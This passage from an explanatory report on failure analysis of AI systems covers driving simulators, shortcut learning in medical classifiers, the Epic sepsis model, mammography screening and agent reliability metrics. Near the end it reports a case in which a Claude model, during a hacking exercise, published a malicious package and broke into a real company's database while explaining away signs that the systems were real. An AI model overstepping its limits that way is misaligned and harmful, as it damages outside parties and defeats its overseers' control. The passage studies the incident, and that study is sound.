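More recent work trains a model to produce failures directly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model that generates sequences of sensor errors that could make a car collide with another at a crossroads. Diffusion models, which are also used in many image generators, turn random noise into a realistic sample in a series of small steps.

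The model starts with no examples of failures. It generates sequences of errors, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on the 10% that came closest to a collision. With each repetition, the sequences come closer to causing a collision. To check the result, Wang and colleagues ran hundreds of millions of plain simulations on a computer cluster over three weeks. The table shows the results for each direction the other car might come from.

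| Other car comes from | Failures per million plain runs | Share of generated runs that fail | Increase in failures per run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | About 147,000 times | 0.80 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | About 430 times | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | About 170 times | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | About 6 times | 0.90 |

The improvement for the south is impressive. Plain sampling took 707.2 million runs to find 1,028 failures, and an older method of steering the samples found none. The diffusion model trained for about 16 hours on one graphics card. The improvement for the north is much smaller, at only sixfold.

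Coverage is roughly the share of known failures that have a generated failure close to them. For the west, more than half of the known failures had no generated failure nearby. A team that used only the generator could not have known this, because finding the missing failures requires the slow plain simulations. A related study, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), found that a single model for all directions missed whole groups of failures because its training was unbalanced, and solved this by training a separate model for each direction.

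These experiments involve two cars at one crossroads. The car under test can only speed up or slow down along a fixed path, and Wang and colleagues set the sensor errors high enough to get a reasonable number of crashes. Readers can learn a good deal about the search method from the results, but almost nothing about how often a real car would crash.

### Simulated camera views

The crossroads simulator supplies positions and speeds, but many current driving systems work from camera images. A *world model* is a network that generates the next camera images from the earlier ones and the car's movement. In *ZYT-World* (2026), the driving software plans a movement, the world model generates the resulting view, and the software plans again. The model generates views for seven cameras, four times a second, on two graphics processors.

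Engineers can use a world model to revisit a failure. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), a test starts with a recording from shortly before the event and then lets the software make its own choices, so engineers can see whether a new version repeats the mistake. For a robotaxi that drove into floodwater, they could rerun the approach as often as they liked without risking a real car.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) uses CARLA, a conventional simulator popular with researchers, to test driving models in situations that are new to them. Each test has two versions of a route, one with a familiar situation and one with an unfamiliar one, so a drop in performance on the second is more likely to be due to the new situation than to a difficult road. People still had to devise and build the new situations.

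### What the simulator leaves out

No search can find a situation that the simulator can't represent. In adaptive stress testing, for example, engineers have to supply the possible disturbances and their probabilities, from expert knowledge or from data. If the simulated school buses have no stop arms, the search can't reveal that the car fails to stop for them. To reproduce the January event in Austin, the simulator would also need a remote assistant who sometimes gives wrong answers, which a simulation of the car alone would leave out.

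The rule of three applies here too, with the same restriction. Three million simulated runs without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate in the simulator is below one in a million. They do not bound the rate of failures from conditions the simulator lacks.

A learned world model reduces how much has to be built by hand, since its training videos may include many stop arms. But it can wrongly predict what follows from an action. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on robot tasks, such as putting a cloth in a basket. They ran the same robot software in each world model and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real robot, and compared the software's failures.

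Even when the world models correctly predicted that the robot would fail, they often got the type of failure wrong. In one example, the real robot dropped the cloth, but in the generated version it reached for the basket instead. An engineer who saw only the generated version would try to fix the robot's choice of target rather than its grip.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at small scene changes that turned success into failure. In one set of tests, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated how much the success rate changed. Moving the basket could ruin the robot's performance while a world model still predicted that it would do well. In a safety test, missing a failure is worse than predicting one that doesn't happen. The tests used robot arms, and the 95.2% figure comes from a comparison with another simulator, so it is only a warning about what might happen with driving.

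*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which describes adapting published driving models to real vehicles, reports more encouraging results from two checks of a world model. When the simulated car followed the path that a human driver had taken, it got through all 90 recorded events, so the simulation itself was not creating failures. The driving software also made nearly the same plans from generated images as from real ones. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames.

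An agreement of 99.0% is good, but the disagreements could easily cluster in the few frames of ordinary driving that present a difficult choice, such as the moment when a stop arm begins to fold. The other road users in these simulations follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. A pedestrian who stepped back in the recording will step back again even if the car now behaves differently, and the simulation won't show a pedestrian jumping out of the way if that didn't happen in the recording. Each simulation starts only 1.2 seconds before the event, so it leaves out any earlier mistakes by the car.

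These checks show that the software responds similarly to real and generated images, but not that a failure found in simulation would happen on a road, or that fixing it would make a car safer there. The tests by Feng and colleagues provide partial evidence, because they used a real car with simulated traffic. According to the company's own road testers, the training workflow in X-World 1.6 has led to better driving, but the report is qualitative and gives no failure rates before and after.

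Companies with cars on the road could test their simulators more directly. After each incident, engineers could check whether the simulator, as it was the day before, could have produced the same situation. If so, the search missed it, and they should improve the search. If not, a longer search would not have found it either, and they should add whatever the simulator lacked.

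## Hidden systematic errors in narrow classifiers

A simulator search looks for failures that a program can recognise, such as collisions. Failures are less visible in systems that classify images or score patients. Developers usually report these systems' errors as an average over thousands of cases, and that average can look excellent even if the system is wrong about most cases of one kind.

These errors often come from *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. Some models learned to rely on the drain and made frequent errors on patients without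 one, including patients not yet treated, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that animals and students do something similar. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to catch such failures, because an X-ray of an untreated lung can look ordinary.

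### How 95% can hide 40%

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right. One subgroup makes up 2% of the cases, and the classifier gets only 40% of those right.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| All other cases | 9,800 | 9,420 | 380 | 96.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The subgroup accounts for 24% of the errors but has little effect on overall accuracy, which would fall only to 94.2% if the classifier got every case in the subgroup wrong and rise only to 96.1% if it did as well there as elsewhere. A developer who compared two versions of the classifier by overall accuracy could easily overlook either change.

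*Subgroup testing*, calculating accuracy separately for each group, exposes the problem if someone has recorded which cases belong to the group and there are enough of them. A test set of 500 would contain about 10 cases from this subgroup, and 4 right answers out of 10 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 12% to 74%. Even 74% is clearly below 95%, so a developer who had decided in advance to check this group would have good reason to worry.

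A low score for one group is weaker evidence of a real weakness when a developer has checked many groups. If 100 groups of 10 cases each all have a true accuracy of 95%, about nine will score 80% or lower by chance. A developer who finds a weak group by searching should therefore test it again on new cases.

### Which hospital took the X-ray?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect the disease using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. As in the hip-fracture study, they measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a patient with the disease above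 one without it.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Testing on data from somewhere else, called *external validation*, can reveal this kind of drop. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its score on the combined images was higher because knowing which hospital an image came from helped predict pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

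Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. A network trained to detect pneumonia could therefore easily use the hospital as a clue. To test this, they varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When the rates at the two hospitals were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on its own test set. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score on its own test set rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the difference in rates.

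The Indiana scores are less certain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital did not score significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital, but they did score worse at the other large hospital.

### Editing the image

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the usual approach. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, taken largely from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones from the much larger NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from around Valencia in Spain, predictive performance fell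 by half. Models trained on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also performed well on X-rays from that source but badly on others.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers trained another network to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the edges of the image and the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then tested these features with *counterfactual edits*, which change only one feature of an input.

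In one test, researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. A side marker should not influence a diagnosis as much as it did here, but these figures come from individual images, so they don't show how much the shortcuts affected accuracy overall.

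Editing images can reveal shortcuts that external validation misses. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at every hospital, a model that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray will beat guessing at every hospital, even if it ignores signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise sex at new hospitals, so some of the performance they kept in Valencia may also have come from shortcuts. However, somebody must first suspect a feature and be able to change it without altering anything else in the image.

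The audit later grew to hundreds of models. Changing a network's design made little difference, but changing its data made a large one, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Researchers have since begun to check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors that each respond to a single cue, such as image sharpness. If a detector can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that cue as a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

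Good data from a single hospital can also go out of date. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set used to develop it and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year later. The patients may also have changed over that time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model used a shortcut.

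### The Epic sepsis model

Much simpler models can also have hidden errors. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model, a form of regression that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right. It still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

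One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so antibiotics are strongly associated with sepsis in old records. On a ward, a warning that depends on the doctor's suspicion comes too late to be much use.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes. The difference in definition may explain some of the gap between the two sets of figures, but later tests elsewhere also gave poor results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic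 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports results from individual tests ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. An average over all hospitals would hide this pattern, even though a warning could matter a great deal for these patients.

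Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients.

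The hospitals still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed a threshold score of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. Even with its own threshold, a hospital would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also tested the model on subgroups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found none for which it did worse than expected given the group's rate of sepsis. The patients excluded from the test may matter more. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the test left out patients who developed sepsis in that time without one. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases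 the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

Hospitals can be slow to replace a model after others have found its errors. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still using the original.

### Slice discovery

Subgroup testing works only if somebody has named the subgroup, and a hospital's records may not state which X-rays show a drain. A radiologist could review every error in the hip-fracture audit, but this is impractical when there are thousands. *Slice discovery* automates the search, a slice being a group of cases that share some feature. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, has three steps:

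1. A model trained on images and text converts each image into a list of numbers. It converts phrases in the same way, so a photograph of a snowy field ends up close to the word "snow".
2. A clustering program groups images that have similar numbers, the same correct label and the same answer from the classifier. Each group then tends to contain one type of error.
3. The program averages the images in a group, subtracts the average for their class and looks for the phrase closest to what remains. If a classifier misses birds in photographs taken indoors, subtracting the average bird might leave something close to "indoors".

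Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino and earlier methods on 1,235 pairs of a dataset and a model, each with at least one known weak slice, meaning a group of inputs on which the model performs poorly. They made some slices rare in the training data, introduced misleading correlations in some, and mislabelled examples in others. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, Domino ranked the slice's correct name first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

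If Domino finds no weaknesses in a classifier, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exist, since it missed nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses known to be present. It was also less useful for shortcuts than for the other two types. On photographs with misleading correlations, a baseline that only sorted images by correct label and the classifier's answer did better. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

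### What newer models add

Later methods use language models to suggest what might be wrong. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) collected sentences from radiology reports that fitted the images a classifier got right better than those it got wrong. A language model used these sentences to propose explanations for the errors, which the program then tested on the images. The method identified chest tubes as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs, and its scores on medical images were about 50% higher than those of Domino and another earlier method. But radiologists had already described the chest-tube shortcut, possibly in text the language model was trained on, so finding an undescribed shortcut would be a harder test.

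*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programs that locate objects in images. A language model proposes a weakness, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision-language model rates how well each object fits the description. The method keeps the proposal if errors become more common as the fit improves. On average, 73% of the 10 objects it ranked highest for a slice belonged there, against 63% for the best competitor. Domino's 36% isn't comparable, because it is the share of slices found. The benchmark is tidier than real life, because its makers replaced every error outside the slices they had defined with the correct answer.

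The Dutch research organisation TNO tried a method like Domino with newer models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) began with a dog-breed classifier that was right for 90% of 887 test images. The method produced nine groups of images with mostly sensible descriptions, such as dogs in snow or on furniture. The classifier's accuracy was only 71% in one group, which GPT-5 mini described as having cluttered backgrounds and blurred images.

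The classifier got 4 of the 14 images in that group wrong. It would get at least that many wrong in about 4% of random sets of 14, and there were nine groups to look through, so the weakness may not be real. The method also left 53% of the images ungrouped, and these included about half of the classifier's errors.

The method did better when Alblas and colleagues planted the problems themselves. They distorted every image in one of five ways, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The method then sorted every image into one of three groups that largely matched the distortions, though it combined snow with rain and blur with one kind of blackout. Such strong distortions are easier to find than a subtle shortcut.

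When images of military vehicles were taken from three videos of Ukraine, the groups mostly matched the videos. The classifier was right on only 44% of the images in one group, nearly all of which came from a single low-quality video. The description of that group listed "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" but not the poor image quality, so an engineer would know where the errors were but not what to fix. Alblas and colleagues conclude that these methods could speed up human checking but can't yet replace it.

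One compromise is to have a person confirm whether selected errors belong to the same group, or slice. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a system that detects toxic comments. For several slices, the method got competitive results with only 2% to 10% of the slice membership labels.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A narrow classifier can still do a lot of good. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for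 them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The programme with AI found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists had less to read. The improvement was similar across age groups and levels of breast density (dense tissue can make tumours hard to see).

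The evidence that AI prevented later cancers is weaker. The difference in the number of cancers that appeared between screenings could easily be due to chance, although the trial did show that AI was not substantially worse. The figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 versus 262), but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. Finding them raises the first figure in the table even if it doesn't help the patient.

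Several features of the task probably made this success possible. Mammograms are fairly standardised, and the question hardly changes from one woman to the next. Most of the evidence is in the image, whereas predicting sepsis depends on a changing illness and on what staff have already done. The screening programme also learns about many of its mistakes, because a missed cancer often appears within two years.

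The setting was also favourable, because the trial tested the system on women from the population that Sweden invites for regular screening, the kind of women it would later help screen. If Transpara relied on some quirk of Swedish equipment, the trial's results would include the effect, good or bad, so a hospital elsewhere would still need to test the system.

The human role may have mattered most. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a woman with a falsely low score lost only the second reading. Radiologists could also dismiss a false mark during a reading they had to do anyway. An alert from the sepsis model, by contrast, interrupts someone who is busy with another patient. The trial compared whole screening programmes and didn't vary these features separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

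Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers overall, but this average does not rule out a subgroup in which it performs poorly. The improvement did not extend to *in-situ* cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and a problem with a rarer type would be much harder to see. The group screened with AI had about 420 cancers, so a type that made up 2% of them would account for about eight. If screening found only three of those eight, instead of the six or seven expected from the average, this would lower the overall figure by less than one percentage point.

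## What failure analysis adds to capability assessment

The Swedish trial measured how well screening with AI works on average. It was a *capability assessment*, a test that measures what a system can do and usually produces a score or success rate. Failure analysts study the cases the same system gets wrong and look for what those cases have in common.

In capability assessment, a single success proves that a system can do a task, barring a lucky guess. No number of successes proves that it always will, although a long run without failures does put an upper limit on how often it fails. Failure analysis needs only one genuine failure to prove that the system can fail at the task.

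### At least one success, or all of them

People who test language models have a measure for each side of this difference. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If every try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

For a single try, the chance of succeeding at least once and the chance of succeeding every time both equal the ordinary success rate. The gap between them widens as the number of tries grows. A system that succeeds 97% of the time is practically certain to succeed at least once in 16 tries, but it will succeed in all 16 only 61% of the time.

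The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. Pass@k suits a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, who needs only one correct proof and can discard the other 15 attempts, whereas a robotaxi can't discard its failures. In the invented fault tree for the school bus, the car illegally passed the bus in about 4 of 10,000 encounters, a success rate of 99.96%. A fleet with that rate would complete 1,000 encounters without an illegal pass about 67% of the time, and 10,000 only about 2% of the time.

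### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google applied both measures to questions that most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 321 questions, added close variants of nearly all of them, and discarded more than half of the resulting families. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A family qualified only if at least three out of four people solved its original question and every question in it had been answered wrongly at least once by an AI model.

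The team asked each of 18 models every question six times, then used the six answers to calculate pass^4, the chance that four tries picked at random would all be right. A model that gets five of the six right has a single-try score of 83%, but its pass^4 is 33%, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. Multiplying the pass^4 values for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 tries right. The table shows four of the models.

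| Model | Single try | At least 1 of 4 tries | All 4 tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and on average they got all 16 tries right for 85.8% of families. This is clearly below their single-try scores but far above the 61% expected if errors were independent, because the errors cluster on particular questions. The best models are close to the extreme case, in which a model always fails the same 3% of questions and never fails any other. About 89% of four-question families would then contain none of the failed questions, so the model would get every try right for those families, however often the questions were repeated.

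Subtracting the third column of figures from the second gives the chance that four tries at one question produce both right and wrong answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra this is 0.4%, so nearly all its failures are on questions it gets wrong every time. For GPT-6 Luna it is about 24%. An engineer could list the questions Astra fails and study them, but a list for Luna would change from one run of the test to the next.

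Failure analysts look for this kind of cluster, and here the clusters were surprisingly small. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its variants, so the failures usually didn't come from a missing skill such as counting. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. The obvious next step would be to change one feature of that variant at a time, as other researchers did with the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

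An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model had answered a more familiar version of the question. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after Kelly and colleagues had changed the riddle's key condition. Cones that close an ordinary lane change a familiar situation in the same way, on a larger scale.

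Because at least one model had already failed each question, the scores don't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. But the team finished collecting questions before 16 of the 18 models came out, so it could not have picked questions to target those 16 models' weaknesses.

### Four dimensions of reliability

*Reliability* is how consistently a system does what it is able to do, across repetitions and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, divided it into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers devised twelve metrics and tested *agents*, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The last column of the table adds an equivalent test for a robotaxi at a school bus.

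| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Equivalent at a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, types of step, order of steps and cost | Replay one stop many times with slightly different sensor noise |
| Robustness (3) | Performance after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Repeat the stop with a dirty lens or an unfamiliar model of bus |
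| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Check whether the car asks for help mainly when it is about to go wrong |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results | Count the illegal passes, and note how close any children were |

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency of outcome on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Five successes in five runs score 1, and three in five score 0.04. No successes in five runs also score 1, because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on capability. A car that illegally passed every school bus would score 1 for consistency, though its pass^k would be zero.

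Failure analysis can show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, which separates agents that an accuracy score would treat as equal. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success on every task. A company could deploy the first agent on the tasks it can do, but would have no safe task to give the second.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26. An apparent failure can result from errors in the test. With all 50 tasks included,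 for example, agents that had solved a task correctly could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

The agents attempted each task five times, along with versions that had reworded instructions, changed data formats or deliberately broken tools. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and had more realistic confidence in their own work, but their consistency between runs improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed.

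The overall score is an equal-weight average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and a different weighting could show a different trend. Rabanser and colleagues excluded safety from the score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

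### What carries over to narrow systems

Both studies test general-purpose models, so their percentages do not show how reliable a robotaxi or an X-ray classifier is. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy may also not hold for a system with a single task.

The measures carry over with some changes. A typical classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so repeating an image adds nothing, and pass^k for that image is either 0 or 1. Families of variants, such as X-rays of the same hip taken at slightly different angles, are therefore more useful for testing a classifier. A robotaxi never approaches the same bus in quite the same way twice, so its ordinary driving supplies both repetition and variation.

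Two classifiers with the same overall accuracy can need different remedies, depending on whether their errors are steady or erratic. If a classifier fails steadily on one subgroup, such as patients with abnormal bones, an auditor can find the weakness and a hospital can plan around it. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, the hospital might gain more from a second reader for every image. Developers have to examine the errors to know which remedy to choose.

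### Waymo's crash record and its recalls

Waymo's driverless cars have an unusually good average safety record, but they also fail repeatedly in specific ways. By Waymo's count, through June 2026 they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. The reduction in injury crashes was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which include other drivers running into the back of a Waymo car.

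Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result is based on 64 Waymo crashes. It also depends on the researchers' judgement, because people don't report about half of all crashes, while for most of the period robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

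Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo also filed at least five recalls over school buses, flooded roads, construction zones, closed freeway lanes and hand signals. Hardly any of these problems would have shown up in the crash figures. Waymo knew of no collisions from the behaviour in its school-bus recall, and Rivers reports that the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't cover freeways anyway. Quartz (2026) notes a related criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

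If one of Waymo's cars had seriously injured a child beside a school bus, the average would barely have changed. The fleet would have had about 4 serious crashes instead of 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers, and its reduction in serious crashes relative to human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

Someone who read only the recalls would be equally badly informed, because nothing in them suggests that the cars crash less often than people do. The two sets of facts are compatible because the crash figures cover all the fleet's driving on surface streets, while each recall concerns what the cars do in one kind of situation. Waymo describes the crash figures as a measure of past performance. It says it judges whether its software is ready by using a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

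### Will more capable systems stop failing?

Some people expect failure analysis to become unnecessary, because capability scores keep rising and a system that never made a mistake would have no failures to find. On this view, perhaps developers should concentrate on improving capability, which would eliminate the failures.

Two imperfect agents can have the same accuracy and fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that testers keep devising harder tasks as the old ones become easy.

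Kelly and colleagues' results give the optimists some support. The share of families in which a model got all 16 tries right rose from 83% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Claude Fable 5.2. Better models clearly make fewer of these mistakes, but it is less clear that they will stop making mistakes they are already able to avoid.

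In a September 2026 report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a real company's database. Throughout the incident, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

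Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output that the original had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but mostly explained it away or ignored it while pursuing its task.

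The company also edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. When the model was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of a real internet made it more likely to write that the target might be real (from about 11% of cases to 88%), but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet made it abandon the original route.

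In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the testing program tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that this version was a simulation. Still, harmful actions did not become steadily rarer as the models became more capable. Greater skill may also have made the original incident worse, since a weaker model might have been unable to register an account and publish the package.

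Anthropic found no single root cause, but extra training on when to stop, including tasks where the right response is to accept failure, reduced the biased reasoning. It had left some of this training out of Mythos 5 and now considers that a mistake. Its pre-release tests did not reveal the problem because they had not included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no legitimate solution. Anthropic has since added such a scenario.

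Narrow systems can fail in a similar way. Waymo's cars had detected the school buses they passed in autumn 2025, so more accurate detection would not have kept them from passing.

### Lists of failures and the human baseline

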